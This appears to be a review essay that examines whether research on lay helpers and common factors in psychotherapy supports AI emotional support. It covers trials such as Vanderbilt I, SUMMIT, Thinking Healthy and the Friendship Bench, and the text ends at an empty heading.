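# What Lay Helper and Common Factors Research Implies for AI Emotional Support

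## What are lay helpers and common factors, and why are they cited in favour of AI support?

Two findings from decades of psychotherapy trials are often cited in favour of emotional support from AI. Lay helpers, who have only brief training, often get results close to those of professional therapists, and therapies with conflicting theories tend to work about equally well. Many researchers explain both findings by common factors, the features that all therapies share, such as a good relationship and the expectation of help. If common factors produce most of therapy's benefit, chatbots might provide much of it, since they can hold a warm, fluent conversation at any hour for very little money.

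### The basic terms

*Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023) starts from the American Psychological Association's account of how psychotherapy differs from talking with a friend. The therapist has specialised education and experience, the relationship serves only the client, and the sessions have a fixed structure. Weekly hour-long sessions with a psychologist about panic attacks meet all three criteria. Psychologists and psychiatrists are specialists, meaning professionals with formal training in mental health care.

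A lay helper is someone without a mental health degree who has taken a short course in giving psychological help. An example is a community health worker who spends a few weeks learning to treat depression by helping people plan rewarding activities. Lay helpers are called "paraprofessionals" in older studies and "non-specialists" or "peers" in newer ones. By the Association's account, the health worker falls between a therapist and a friend, because she offers structure and one-sided attention but lacks the specialised education.

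Specific techniques are procedures that belong to a particular therapy. In exposure, a patient who fears buses rides them repeatedly until the fear fades. Exposure is part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that uses exercises to change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Common factors are the elements that all credible therapies share. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) name the relationship between patient and therapist, the patient's expectations, and a rationale that explains why the patient has problems and what can help. A CBT therapist may explain panic as a false alarm of the body and a psychoanalyst may trace it to a buried conflict, but both give the patient an explanation.

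Castonguay (1993), in *"Common Factors" and "Nonspecific Variables"*, defined a common factor as anything present in more than one form of therapy, including techniques. Psychodynamic and behavioural therapists both correct false beliefs, for example. He objected that many writers treated "common" and "nonspecific" as synonyms, which confined the idea to vague aspects of the relationship. McAleavey and Castonguay (2015), in *The process of change in psychotherapy*, later suggested that the split between common and unique factors may be a false one, since neither exists without the other.

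Alliance is the bond between helper and patient and their agreement on goals and tasks, a definition that goes back to the psychologist Edward Bordin. A man who has withdrawn since losing his job has a strong alliance with his helper if he trusts her, they both want him to see his friends again, and they both think a weekly plan of outings is the way to do it. Researchers usually measure alliance by questionnaire. A good alliance can include friction, because therapists sometimes have to challenge a patient. *From Alliance to Nexus*, a conceptual paper on digital therapeutic relationships, describes these "ruptures" as temporary dips in the alliance.

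Expectancy is how much a person expects a treatment to help. A researcher might measure it by asking a client, before the first session, how much better he thinks he will feel in three months.

### Where the common factors idea came from

The American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig set out the idea of common factors in *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy* (1936). Its motto comes from *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Dodo ends a race by declaring that everybody has won. Rosenzweig observed that psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and others could all point to cures, and that each group took its cures as proof of a theory that contradicted the others. He argued that a cure therefore could not prove the theory behind it, and that the factors that actually helped might be ones no school had named.

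Rosenzweig proposed several common factors. One was catharsis, the relief of letting emotion out, and another was the personality of a good therapist, which seemed to help in a way nobody could define. Any therapeutic doctrine could also give the patient a consistent scheme for reorganizing a disordered mind. And since the parts of a personality affect one another, a change at any significant point could spread to the whole.

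Rosenzweig assumed "for purposes of exposition" that all therapies do equally well, though later writers often credit him with observing it. He called the assumption "not well-founded", because some treatments very likely suit some cases better than others. He concluded that the choice of method matters little if the therapist has an effective personality and has mastered a system of concepts and keeps to it, and if that system bears in some significant way on the patient's problems.

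Grencavage and Norcross (1990) recount a meeting, reported in 1940, at which Rosenzweig, Carl Rogers and therapists of other schools agreed on a list of elements their therapies shared, including support, insight, behaviour change and a good therapeutic relationship. In *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), the psychiatrist Jerome Frank argued that patients change when the factors common to all therapies operate together. He called a therapy's explanation of distress its "myth" because followers seemed to keep believing it even when the therapy failed. He held that a trusting relationship was necessary for everything else but not enough on its own.

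*A Narrative Review of the Active Ingredients in Psychotherapy* (Herbener, Klincewicz and Damholdt, 2024) reports that Grencavage and Norcross found 89 proposed common factors in 50 publications. The therapeutic relationship came up most often (26 times), followed by venting emotion (19) and hope or expectation (13).

Today's most influential version is the contextual model of the psychologist Bruce Wampold. It needs an initial bond before anything else can happen, because a patient who meets a stranger decides quickly whether to trust that person. From there the model has three routes to benefit:

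- A real relationship, in which each person is genuine and sees the other accurately. The patient can confess to an affair, say, without the risk that the therapist will walk away, and the contact meets a basic need to belong.
- Expectation. The therapist offers a convincing explanation and a treatment that follows from it, and the patient comes to believe that the problem can be solved.
- Healthy actions that the treatment prompts. Techniques count here, though for an unusual reason. Thinking less harshly about oneself is good for a person whether or not harsh thoughts caused the depression.

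Wampold contrasts this with what he calls the medical model, in which each technique treats a particular cause of a particular disorder, so the right technique should work better than the wrong one.

In *Expanding the Lens of Evidence-Based Practice in Psychotherapy*, Laska, Gurman and Wampold (2014) list five things a therapy must contain on the common factors view: an emotionally charged bond, a confiding setting, a psychological explanation of the distress, the patient's acceptance of that explanation as a believable way forward, and procedures that get the patient to do something helpful. They add that a "mere 'relationship'" with a therapist does not meet these requirements, and that supportive counselling is different from therapy of this kind.

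### How to read a treatment trial

Patients often improve for reasons unrelated to the treatment. *Healing in a Social Context* (Wampold, 2021) divides the course of a disorder during treatment into three kinds of effects: natural effects, which would have happened anyway; specific effects, which the particular treatment produces; and contextual effects, which include those of the relationship. The comparison group determines how much of these effects a trial's result includes.

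In an invented trial, four groups of depressed adults all start at about 16 points on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher is worse. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, is 5 points. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Group | Average score after ten weeks | Effect size of lay help against this group |
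|---|---|---|
| Waiting list: no help until the trial ends | 13 | 0.8 |
| Active control: friendly weekly phone calls | 11 | 0.4 |
| Lay helpers | 9 | |
| Specialists | 8.5 | −0.1 |

The lay helpers' patients did equally well in both comparisons, but the helpers' effect is large against the waiting list and half that size against the phone calls. The waiting list controls only for the improvement that comes with time, while the phone calls also control for some of what attention and hope contribute.

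Active controls vary widely in quality. Laska and colleagues describe a trial with people who had post-traumatic stress disorder after road accidents, in which therapists in the supportive comparison group gave little advice and took care not to encourage driving. If a patient asked directly about a journey, the therapist told them to listen to their body. Patients in such a group have a relationship with a therapist but no treatment plan, so a trial in which another therapy does better doesn't show how much the common factors contribute when all of them are present.

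In the table, lay helpers do half a point worse than specialists. To test whether lay helpers are as good, researchers set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall they would accept, say 1.5 points. They then calculate the range of true differences that fits the data. With 50 people in each group, the range runs from lay helpers doing 1.5 points better to 2.5 points worse. The half-point difference is not statistically significant, but the lay helpers have not passed the test, because a shortfall of more than 1.5 points remains possible. With 300 people in each group, the range narrows to between 0.3 points better and 1.3 points worse, so they pass.

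### The argument from lay helpers to AI

The argument for AI support combines the two lines of research. Its steps, which come from different authors, are as follows.

1. Lay helpers get results that match those of professionals.
2. Therefore advanced training adds little.
3. Therefore the common factors, which a lay helper can supply, do the work.
4. An AI system can supply the common factors.
5. Therefore an AI system can deliver most of the benefit of therapy.

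The argument for AI support starts with the claim that lay helpers usually do better than control conditions and about as well as professionals. Christensen and Jacobson (1994) reached this conclusion in a well-known paper, *Who (or What) Can Do Psychotherapy*, and urged researchers to compare nonprofessional treatments with professional ones instead of comparing professional therapies with one another. As the "what" in the title suggests, they also counted self-administered materials and self-help groups among the promising nonprofessional treatments, so the reasoning already extended from helpers without degrees to treatment without a helper.

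The claim that common factors make therapy effective draws on the similar results of rival therapies as well as on lay helpers. Some patients' accounts also fit this claim. In *Beyond effectiveness in eHealth trials*, a study of a support programme for distressed healthcare workers, participants mentioned exercises such as mindful breathing and problem-solving, but most often credited their confidence in the programme and how well they got on with the provider. The researchers say this indirect finding cannot settle the debate. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* argues that similar results don't prove that therapies work in the same way, because two treatments can be equally effective through different mechanisms.

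Giotakos (2025) makes the most direct case for extending the common factors to AI. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* argues that AI therapy applications already draw on these factors, and that building in more of them, above all an empathetic relationship, should make the applications more effective. This conclusion is milder than the fifth premise, since Giotakos expects a hybrid of AI and human therapists. Bordin's older definition of the alliance also supports the case for AI. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance* notes that Bordin placed the alliance between a person who seeks change and a "change agent", and thought it could arise outside therapy, so his definition could include an app.

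A different argument, easily confused with the one from lay helpers, often appears in chatbot marketing. Grodniewicz and Hohol call it the "efficacy overflow argument", which holds that a chatbot is evidence-based if it uses the principles of a therapy that trials support. They reject it because the trials tested trained therapists over many one-to-one sessions. The two arguments also conflict, because the overflow argument assumes that a therapy's techniques are what heal, while the argument from lay helpers assumes that techniques matter little.

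### Who disputes it

Most published criticism concerns the fourth premise. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, take no side on whether common factors or techniques matter more. They argue that the contextual model, read closely, poses a problem for AI therapy because two of the model's routes may depend on what the helper is as well as what the helper does.

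Their "genuineness gap" concerns the relationship. When a patient confesses something expecting contempt and meets acceptance instead, the patient learns from it because the acceptance seems to show what another person, who now knows the worst, really thinks. A patient who knows that a chatbot has no opinion of anyone cannot draw that inference, however kind its words are. The "credibility gap" concerns expectation. Patients already have ideas about who can help them, and a therapist's standing as a recognised health professional makes them readier to believe in the treatment and stick with it.

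Herbener and Damholdt think that more human-like conversation will not easily close either gap. They also concede that people differ in how much of a mind they see in a machine. Lay helpers are an interesting test of the theory because they lack a professional's standing but can clearly care.

In 2024, Herbener and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of how chatbot therapy works. The studies covered the therapeutic relationship, emotional venting and changes in thinking, but the reviewers judged the methods too weak for firm conclusions. They warned against assuming that chatbots help people in the same ways therapists do.

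Grodniewicz and Hohol see three obstacles to AI therapy and think all of them can be overcome. First, nobody knows for certain what makes human therapy effective, so developers do not know what to build. Second, therapy may require a relationship that only humans can offer. Third, therapy may be too open-ended for narrow AI, meaning systems that handle only well-defined problems. This last worry reflects the technology of June 2023, when many mental health chatbots still used simple dialogue systems that picked replies from a script.

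Chang and Ruffman (2026) are less optimistic about AI replacing therapists. In *A conceptual review*, they include ethical consideration, practical wisdom, empathy and theory of mind (the ability to work out what another person believes and feels) among the components of good therapy. They conclude that current language models can give some structured guidance and basic support but cannot reliably replace professional care. The contextual model's three routes do not include ethics or practical wisdom, so part of the disagreement is about what a therapist has to do besides relieve symptoms.

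A work group of the American Psychological Association's psychotherapy division goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, 2026), which is guidance, not Association policy. The group holds that AI should assist therapists and never replace them, and that the therapeutic relationship "cannot be delegated", because a therapist has a stake in what happens to the patient and a model does not. It does not expect better systems to change this. Much of this is a claim of principle that trials measuring symptoms could neither confirm nor refute.

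## Do lay helpers get results as good as trained therapists?

Researchers who compare lay helpers directly with trained therapists usually find little difference in how much patients improve. This finding is the first step in the argument for AI support. But most of the comparisons were too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients. The strongest recent trial was large enough, but its lay helpers were nurses, midwives and doulas who had to pass competence tests and then worked under expert supervision.

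### Professors as therapists

The best-known comparison is the Vanderbilt I study, which the psychologists Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley published in 1979. They wanted to separate the effects of specific techniques from those of common factors. They reasoned that an experienced therapist offers both, while a kind person without training offers only the common factors, so the therapists' patients should improve more if techniques add anything.

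*The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes how Strupp and Hadley compared therapists with untrained college professors who had a reputation for warmth and an interest in students. Students with general interpersonal difficulties saw a therapist or a professor twice a week for three to four months. The professors could talk with them in whatever way they thought would help. Students in both groups improved more than those in two control groups, and the therapists' patients did not do significantly better than the professors'. Strupp and Hadley concluded that the benefit came from factors "inherent in any benign human relationship".

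Each group had only about 15 patients, so the study could reliably detect only a large difference between them. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 15 is the square root of 1/15 + 1/15, or about 0.37 standard deviations. A difference is statistically significant only if it is about twice its standard error, here about 0.75 standard deviations. Because measured differences scatter around the true one, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or one standard deviation, for an 80% chance of a significant result. Researchers already call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large. If the therapists had truly been better by half a standard deviation, a study of this size would have failed to find a significant difference about three times in four.

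The professors' patients may have done slightly worse than the therapists'. Stein and Lambert (1984) recalculated the results of many such studies on a common scale and found the professors' patients about 0.2 standard deviations behind, as rated by both independent clinicians and the helpers themselves. With 15 patients per group, a measured gap of 0.2 is consistent with anything from a therapist advantage of 0.9 to a professor advantage of 0.5. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.2 would take about 390 patients in each group.

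Another weakness is that Strupp picked the professors for their warmth but never checked that the therapists were equally warm. He wrote in 1998 that he should have matched the two groups on this in advance. If the professors were warmer, their warmth could have made up for the techniques they lacked, and the equal results would not show that techniques are useless.

Two later studies used the same design. Burlingame and Barlow applied it to group therapy, using professors whom students already sought out for personal advice, and again found no significant difference. Anderson, Crowley and colleagues (2015), in *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, addressed Strupp's regret by measuring the helpers' interpersonal skills before the study began, such as warmth, empathy, fluent speech and the ability to persuade people and raise their hopes. From 56 doctoral students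 who applied, the researchers used a questionnaire and a simulated therapy task to choose 23, some with high skills and some with low. Eleven had completed at least two years of clinical psychology training. The other twelve had no clinical training and came mostly from fields such as biology, chemistry and history.

Anderson and colleagues then screened 2,713 undergraduates for severe distress and interviewed the most distressed to confirm a psychological disorder. Forty-five of these students had seven sessions with one of the helpers, and 20 had no treatment. The helpers could use whatever strategies they liked. Clients of the highly skilled helpers improved more than clients of the less skilled ones and reported a better alliance from the first session. Clinical training made a negligible difference to either result.

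This study is the clearest evidence that some untrained people are good at helping, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of training. It had just over 20 clients in each group, so its comparison of trained and untrained helpers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The trained helpers were also still students, and none of the clients had been looking for therapy.

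### The dispute over pooled studies

Reviewers tried to get around small samples by combining many studies. In 1979 the psychologist Joseph Durlak reviewed more than 40 studies that compared paraprofessionals (the older word for lay helpers) with professionals. He concluded that the paraprofessionals' results were as good or better, whatever the quality of the research design.

Michael Nietzel and Steven Fisher soon rejected nearly all of Durlak's studies in a critique. Stein and Lambert sided with them, judging that most of the studies were inconclusive or had serious problems of internal validity, meaning that something other than the helpers might explain the results. If a clinic sends its milder cases to volunteers, for example, the volunteers will look good even if they are less effective. Combining 40 studies with this flaw makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

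In 1984 John Hattie, Christopher Sharpley and H. Jane Rogers pooled earlier studies statistically and concluded that patients of paraprofessionals improved more than patients of professionals. Berman and Norton (1985), in *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?*, objected that this conclusion rested on unsuitable studies and invalid statistics. They dropped the problematic studies, reorganised the data and found that the two groups of patients improved about equally. Professionals seemed slightly better with older patients and in brief treatments. Berman and Norton concluded that the evidence did not show that paraprofessionals were better or that professionals had any substantial advantage.

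Their result has held up as a summary of that literature, but careful pooling cannot remove the limits of the trials behind it. In almost half of the studies Stein and Lambert examined, therapists could use any treatment they liked or the researchers described the therapy only vaguely. Stein and Lambert also left out many studies of behavioural techniques, partly because those studies had fewer than three therapists in a group. The older studies therefore provide little evidence on whether lay helpers can match professionals at a demanding, well-defined procedure such as exposure.

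*The involvement of paraprofessionals for anxiety and depressive disorders* (2005), a later review from the medical research network Cochrane, used stricter standards and included only randomised trials that measured symptoms. It found five comparisons of paraprofessionals with professionals, with 106 patients in total. The pooled difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.23 in one direction to 0.40 in the other. The reviewers thought this was too little evidence for any conclusion about how the two groups compare.

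They were more confident that paraprofessionals help. In three trials with 188 women, the odds of a poor outcome were about 70% lower with a volunteer paraprofessional than in the control groups. In 2005, then, there was stronger evidence that lay helpers beat no treatment than that they equal professionals.

### Does training or experience improve results?

If lay helpers match professionals, differences in training among professionals should not matter much either. Reviewers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether they do. Allen Bergin reviewed 48 studies in 1971 and found positive results in 53% of those with experienced therapists but 18% of those with inexperienced ones. Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass (1977) examined several hundred studies and found a correlation of zero between therapists' years of experience and their patients' improvement.

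The zero is weak evidence about what veteran therapists add, because only about 30% of the therapists in Smith and Glass's studies had five or more years of training and experience. In a similar review from 1982, the average was under three years. Stein and Lambert also pointed out that researchers usually counted training and practice together as "experience" and ignored age, so the effect of training is hard to separate from the effects of practice and age.

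Comparisons of senior and junior therapists within the same study avoid some of these problems. Auerbach and Johnson's 1977 review of them found a modest advantage for experience, smaller than they had expected. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience* reports that Stein and Lambert reached a similar conclusion in 1995, linking experience to slightly better outcomes and fewer dropouts, but that more recent comparisons have generally found no advantage. All of these studies compared different therapists at one point in time, so if a clinic gave its hardest patients to senior staff, the comparison would understate the benefit of experience.

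In *Is Training Effective?*, Hill, Baumann and colleagues followed the same 23 doctoral trainees in a psychotherapy clinic for 12 to 42 months. Clients' ratings of their alliance with the trainees rose, and the trainees got better at using helping skills and understanding their cases. These gains could come from practice as much as from teaching, and the study had no untrained helpers for comparison.

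Polipo and colleagues report that nobody has yet tested whether psychotherapy training builds interpersonal skills more than training for other helping professions. They have published a plan to compare students of psychotherapy, nursing, teaching, and science or engineering at three stages of their degrees. If nursing and teaching students gain as much as psychotherapy students, that would help explain why lay helpers from those professions do well.

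The value of training may also depend on the problem. *Effects of Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents Revisited* (Weisz, Weiss and colleagues, 1995) pooled 150 studies that compared treated young people with a control group. The paraprofessionals were mostly parents, teachers and others whom the researchers had trained to give one particular treatment. Across all problems combined, they had larger effects than professionals or students in training. The pattern changed when Weisz and colleagues separated anxious, depressed or withdrawn young people from those with problems such as aggression and disobedience.

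| Helper | Effect size for anxiety, depression and withdrawal | Effect size for aggression and disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Students in professional training | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Paraprofessionals | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Professionals had a large effect on anxious and depressed young people, and paraprofessionals had almost none. Paraprofessionals did best with conduct problems, perhaps because a parent who learns to reward good behaviour can do so all day. Averaging over both kinds of problem would have hidden these large, opposite differences. The older reviews that found the two groups roughly equal could have hidden similar differences.

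The table compares helpers from different studies, though, and the paraprofessionals' figures come from only nine of them. When Weisz and colleagues repeated the analysis with an older method that weights every study equally, the pattern disappeared. But their 1987 review, which covered a separate set of studies, also found that more training went with better results for anxious and withdrawn children. It found no difference between the three groups for conduct problems. The professionals' advantage with anxious and depressed children is therefore the better-supported half of the table, and anxiety and depression are also the problems for which people most often propose AI support.

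### The SUMMIT trial

*Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports on SUMMIT, a trial large enough to detect small differences. The researchers calculated in advance that they needed 431 patients for each type of helper, almost thirty times as many as Strupp and Hadley had. They enrolled 1,230 adults in Toronto, the Chicago area and North Carolina who were pregnant or had recently given birth. All scored at least 10 on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 30, with higher scores for worse symptoms. The average at the start was 15.8. The trial excluded people with active suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or current substance misuse.

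The researchers offered every patient six to eight weekly sessions of behavioural activation, a short therapy that helps people plan enjoyable or meaningful activities and stop avoiding things. The manual drew partly on a programme for lay counsellors in India. A computer randomly assigned 617 patients to a non-specialist and 613 to a specialist, and also assigned each patient to video or in-person sessions.

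The non-specialists were lay helpers in that they had no mental health training and had never given psychotherapy. But they were also health workers who had cared for pregnant women and new mothers. *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)* (Singla, Meltzer-Brody and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers planned to choose and prepare each group.

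| | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Nurses, midwives and doulas | Psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers with at least five years of giving therapy |
| Selection | Interview and a scored role-play with a mock patient | Location, interest, availability and good professional standing |
| Workshop | Four days | Three days |
| Tests before treating trial patients | Exam, role-play with an actor, eight-week internship with supervision | The same |
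| Support during the trial | Regular meetings with an expert (weekly in the original plan) and monthly scoring of recorded sessions | Meetings with peers, and advice from an expert on request |

Only people who passed the tests treated patients in the trial. The non-specialists also did a role-play at their interview, which removed unpromising applicants before training began.

Three months after joining, patients of non-specialists scored 9.27 on average and patients of specialists scored 8.91, a difference of 0.36 points (higher scores are worse). Singla and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to 10% of the specialists' score, or 0.89 points. Allowing for chance, they calculated that the true shortfall was probably no larger than 0.86, so the non-specialists passed the test of non-inferiority.

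The non-specialists passed narrowly, and the result depended on the statistical convention. The researchers used a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side that matters. A two-sided 95% interval, which many trials use, would have reached about 0.96 and exceeded the margin. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as how depressed they were at the start, the one-sided limit fell to 0.77 and the two-sided limit to about 0.85, so the non-specialists passed under either convention.

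The margin was also strict. According to Singla and colleagues, psychotherapy trials usually accept shortfalls of 24% to 60%, and patients would need a change of about four points on this questionnaire to find it important, though the lowest estimate is 1.4. A third of a point is therefore far too small for a patient to notice.

Most of the other results were similar. Non-specialists were also non-inferior to specialists in treating anxiety, with average patient scores of 6.44 and 6.36 respectively on a scale from 0 to 21. Satisfaction and alliance ratings were nearly the same in both groups. Among severely depressed patients, depression scores fell from about 22 to between 11 and 11.5 with either kind of helper, so the non-specialists' success was not limited to mild cases. Patients in both groups attended about six sessions on average. Treatment by video was also non-inferior to treatment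 in person, which suggests that the helper does not have to be in the room.

Which helper a patient saw made little difference even within each group. Differences between the trial's 67 providers accounted for about 2% of the variation in depression scores, though this estimate is uncertain and the true figure could be as high as 8%. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research in which the figure was between 6% and 9%. The trial may have narrowed the differences between providers by selecting them for competence and giving them all the same manual.

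At the start, 61% of patients said they would prefer a specialist, 2% preferred a non-specialist and the rest had no preference. The result held when the researchers took these preferences into account, which seems to weaken the idea that patients need a helper with professional standing. But all the helpers introduced themselves as a "SUMMIT treatment provider" to reduce the influence of preferences, and the non-specialists worked for a university hospital programme that had trained them. Patients may have trusted them more than they would have trusted an unknown volunteer because of the institution.

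Independent raters listened to at least 5% of the recorded sessions and scored how faithfully specialists and non-specialists delivered the treatment. Non-specialists scored higher. Singla and colleagues suggest that regular supervision kept them close to the manual, or that they followed it more carefully because it was the first therapy they had given.

The fidelity scores did not predict how much patients improved, but this is only weak evidence that techniques hardly matter. Every helper had already shown competence, so the scores probably varied too little for a link with improvement to show up. The checklist also combined treatment-specific skills, such as setting an agenda, with general ones, such as working together and not judging the patient. A high score could therefore reflect good technique or a good relationship.

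### What equal results cannot show

Patients of both kinds of helper improved by six to seven points in SUMMIT, but the trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much of that improvement was natural recovery. If most of it was, the two groups would look similar even if one kind of helper were clearly better at treating depression.

Comparing patients who attended sessions with the few who never did gives a rough idea of how much the treatment itself achieves. Those who never attended averaged 11.03 points at three months, almost five points below the whole sample's starting average. Patients who attended at least one session averaged 8.98, about two points lower. The comparison is unreliable, because people who never turn up may differ from those who do, and Singla and colleagues did not plan it in advance. But if treatment itself lowers scores by about two points, a shortfall too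 small to matter to one patient could still be a sizeable share of the benefit. The shortfall of 0.36 would be almost a fifth of it, and the largest shortfall the trial could not rule out, 0.86, would be about two fifths.

Singla and colleagues answer that leaving depressed mothers untreated would arguably have been unethical, because earlier trials had already shown that behavioural activation works. They add that their patients improved more than untreated patients in those trials. This makes it unlikely that both groups of patients merely recovered on their own, but it does not show exactly how much either group of helpers benefited them.

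Equal outcomes can also have different causes. Suppose a nurse's patients improve by one point because of her warmth and one because she follows the manual carefully, while a psychologist's patients improve by half a point because of his warmth and one and a half because he adapts the plan to each person. Both groups improve by two points, but that wouldn't mean the psychologist's skill was worthless, or that a helper with the nurse's warmth could replace her without anyone checking that the exercises got done. In SUMMIT, the non-specialists had close supervision and the specialists did not, so supervision may have made up for inexperience.

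The second and third steps of the argument for AI support go beyond the evidence. SUMMIT supports the second step, that advanced training adds little, only for one short, simple treatment and for patients whom someone else had already screened for suicidal intent and psychosis. It did not measure specialists' ability to recognise those conditions or to treat people who have them.

The third step is the claim that common factors produce the benefit. SUMMIT can't test this because both kinds of helper used the same techniques from the same manual. The whole benefit could have come from behavioural activation itself, which both nurses and psychologists were able to teach. Strupp and Hadley's study supports the claim better because the professors had no manual, but it had only 15 patients per group, and the helpers were chosen for their warmth. To find out whether techniques matter, researchers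 need to keep the helpers the same and change the treatment.

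## What did the successful lay helpers have behind them?

The non-specialists in SUMMIT had a manual, a competence test and regular meetings with an expert. Most other trials of lay helpers took place in low- and middle-income countries and tested task-sharing, which means training lay helpers to deliver treatments that specialists would otherwise give. In all four of the best-known programmes, the helpers followed a written method and worked under supervision. In three of them, they also had a set way to pass on patients who were in danger or not improving. Supporters of task-sharing often stress how short the training was. One programme that more than halved the rate of depression trained its helpers for two days, with a one-day refresher later.

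### Four programmes tested against usual care

Researchers compared each programme with enhanced usual care, meaning the ordinary local service plus improvements such as extra training for doctors or more regular visits.

| | Thinking Healthy, rural Pakistan | Friendship Bench, Zimbabwe | Problem Management Plus, Pakistan | Healthy Activity Program, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 903 depressed pregnant women | 573 clinic patients with depression or anxiety symptoms | 346 distressed adults in Peshawar | 495 adults with moderately severe to severe depression |
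| Helpers | Government health workers from the same villages | Women employed by the health authority, average age 53 | Nine people with 12 to 16 years of education and no clinical experience | Eleven lay counsellors |
| Training | Two days, plus a one-day refresher | Nine days | Eight days, then three supervised practice cases | Three weeks, then a six-month internship |
| Competence test | None described | None described | Role plays | Role plays and ratings of therapy quality |
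| Sessions | 16 over about 11 months | Six, of 30 to 45 minutes | Five, of 90 minutes | Six to eight, of 30 to 40 minutes |
| Supervision | Half a day each month, in groups | Senior health promotion officers, with recordings of every session | Two hours a week, in groups | Weekly in groups, and individually twice a month |
| Route for emergencies | None described | Supervisor or psychiatrist | Local hospital | Specialist care |
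| Result, lay help against usual care | 77% against 47% free of major depression at six months | 14% against 50% with marked depression symptoms at six months | Depression score 6.3 against 9.3 (out of 21) at three months | 64% against 39% in remission at three months |

Assuming training days of about seven hours, classroom teaching ranged from about 20 to about 100 hours. Of the three programmes with results in percentages, the one with the longest training, in India, had the smallest advantage over usual care. The Indian trial admitted only people with moderately severe or severe depression, and each trial had a different comparison group, so this doesn't mean that training is unimportant.

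Thinking Healthy had the most informative comparison. Rahman, Malik and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive behaviour therapy-based intervention by community health workers for mothers with depression*, trained Lady Health Workers, village women who had finished secondary school and each looked after about 100 households. The manual set out every session step by step. The health worker listened, gently asked what the mother believed about her health, involved the family, and agreed with the mother on things to try before the next visit.

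Mothers in the comparison group had the same number of visits on the same schedule, from Lady Health Workers who also had monthly supervision but not the special training. By six months after the birth, 47% of these mothers had recovered. In an earlier study in the same area, 24% of depressed mothers had recovered without treatment. The recovery rate with Thinking Healthy was 77%, so about 24 percentage points of that might be natural recovery, 23 the effect of regular visits, and 30 the effect of the training and the manual.

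This split is rough. The 24% comes from a different study, and the training covered listening as well as exercises, so the last 30 points do not measure technique alone. Still, familiar, regular and supervised visitors achieved much less without the method than with it.

The babies' growth, the trial's main planned outcome, did not improve. The mothers' recovery was a secondary outcome, and depression was still less common in the treated group at 12 months (27% against 59%). J-PAL's *Short- and Long-Term Impacts of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Maternal Depression*, a summary from a poverty research network, reports that another team still found lower rates seven years later.

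The Friendship Bench uses problem-solving therapy. *Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention on Symptoms* (Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) tested it in 24 clinics in Harare, when Zimbabwe had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people. The patient and helper sat on a bench in a quiet spot outside the clinic. The helper followed a detailed script, asking questions to help the patient list her problems, such as unemployment, choose one, find a workable solution and agree on a plan.

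The clinics also kept track of patients throughout treatment. Helpers phoned or visited people who missed an appointment. After the third session they repeated the symptom questionnaire, and a psychiatrist assessed anyone who had got worse or had suicidal thoughts. At six months, 2% of the treated group had suicidal thoughts, compared with 12% of the comparison group.

The trial tested several kinds of support together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the conversations on the bench. Patients also got supportive text messages and calls, and could join a group where people shared their experiences while crocheting bags to sell. About two thirds went to at least one group meeting. The interviewers who measured the outcomes might also have noticed a bench at some clinics and guessed which trial arm the patients were in.

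*A guide to selecting psychological interventions* (2025) lists a later trial of the Friendship Bench, from 2023, among people with HIV in Zimbabwe. It found no benefit for depression or distress at 12 months, although 88% of the patients attended all six sessions. A method that worked in one trial can therefore fail in another, even when attendance is high.

Problem Management Plus, from the World Health Organization, addresses several kinds of distress at once. *Effect of a Multicomponent Behavioral Intervention in Adults Impaired by Psychological Distress* (Rahman, Hamdani and colleagues, 2016) describes how lay helpers taught slow breathing, a problem-solving procedure, behavioural activation, and ways to strengthen social support. A master trainer taught local mental health specialists for six days, and the specialists then taught and supervised the helpers. The trainer continued to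 supervise the specialists by Skype, and one specialist sat in on a tenth of the sessions.

Treated patients' depression and anxiety scores both ended about three points lower than the comparison group's, roughly twice the smallest difference that matters to patients. Patients in the comparison group saw a doctor at least once and could ask for another appointment, while treated patients had up to seven and a half hours of individual attention. Some of the benefit probably came from that extra time rather than the particular strategies.

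The Healthy Activity Program, a form of behavioural activation, gave its counsellors the longest preparation. *The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment* (Patel, Weobong and colleagues, 2017) reports that trainees treated patients in clinics under supervision for six months before the trial began. Only those who met the competence standards took part. During the trial, the counsellors met weekly in groups of four to six to score recordings of one another's sessions on a quality scale. Patients who did not respond could go on to specialist care.

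Treated patients ended about 7.5 points lower than the comparison group on a standard depression questionnaire, a difference of half a standard deviation. *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme* (Weobong, Weiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that the programme was still effective at 12 months. But more than a third of the patients were not in remission at three months, so even well-prepared lay helpers need somewhere to refer people.

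### What the pooled trials show

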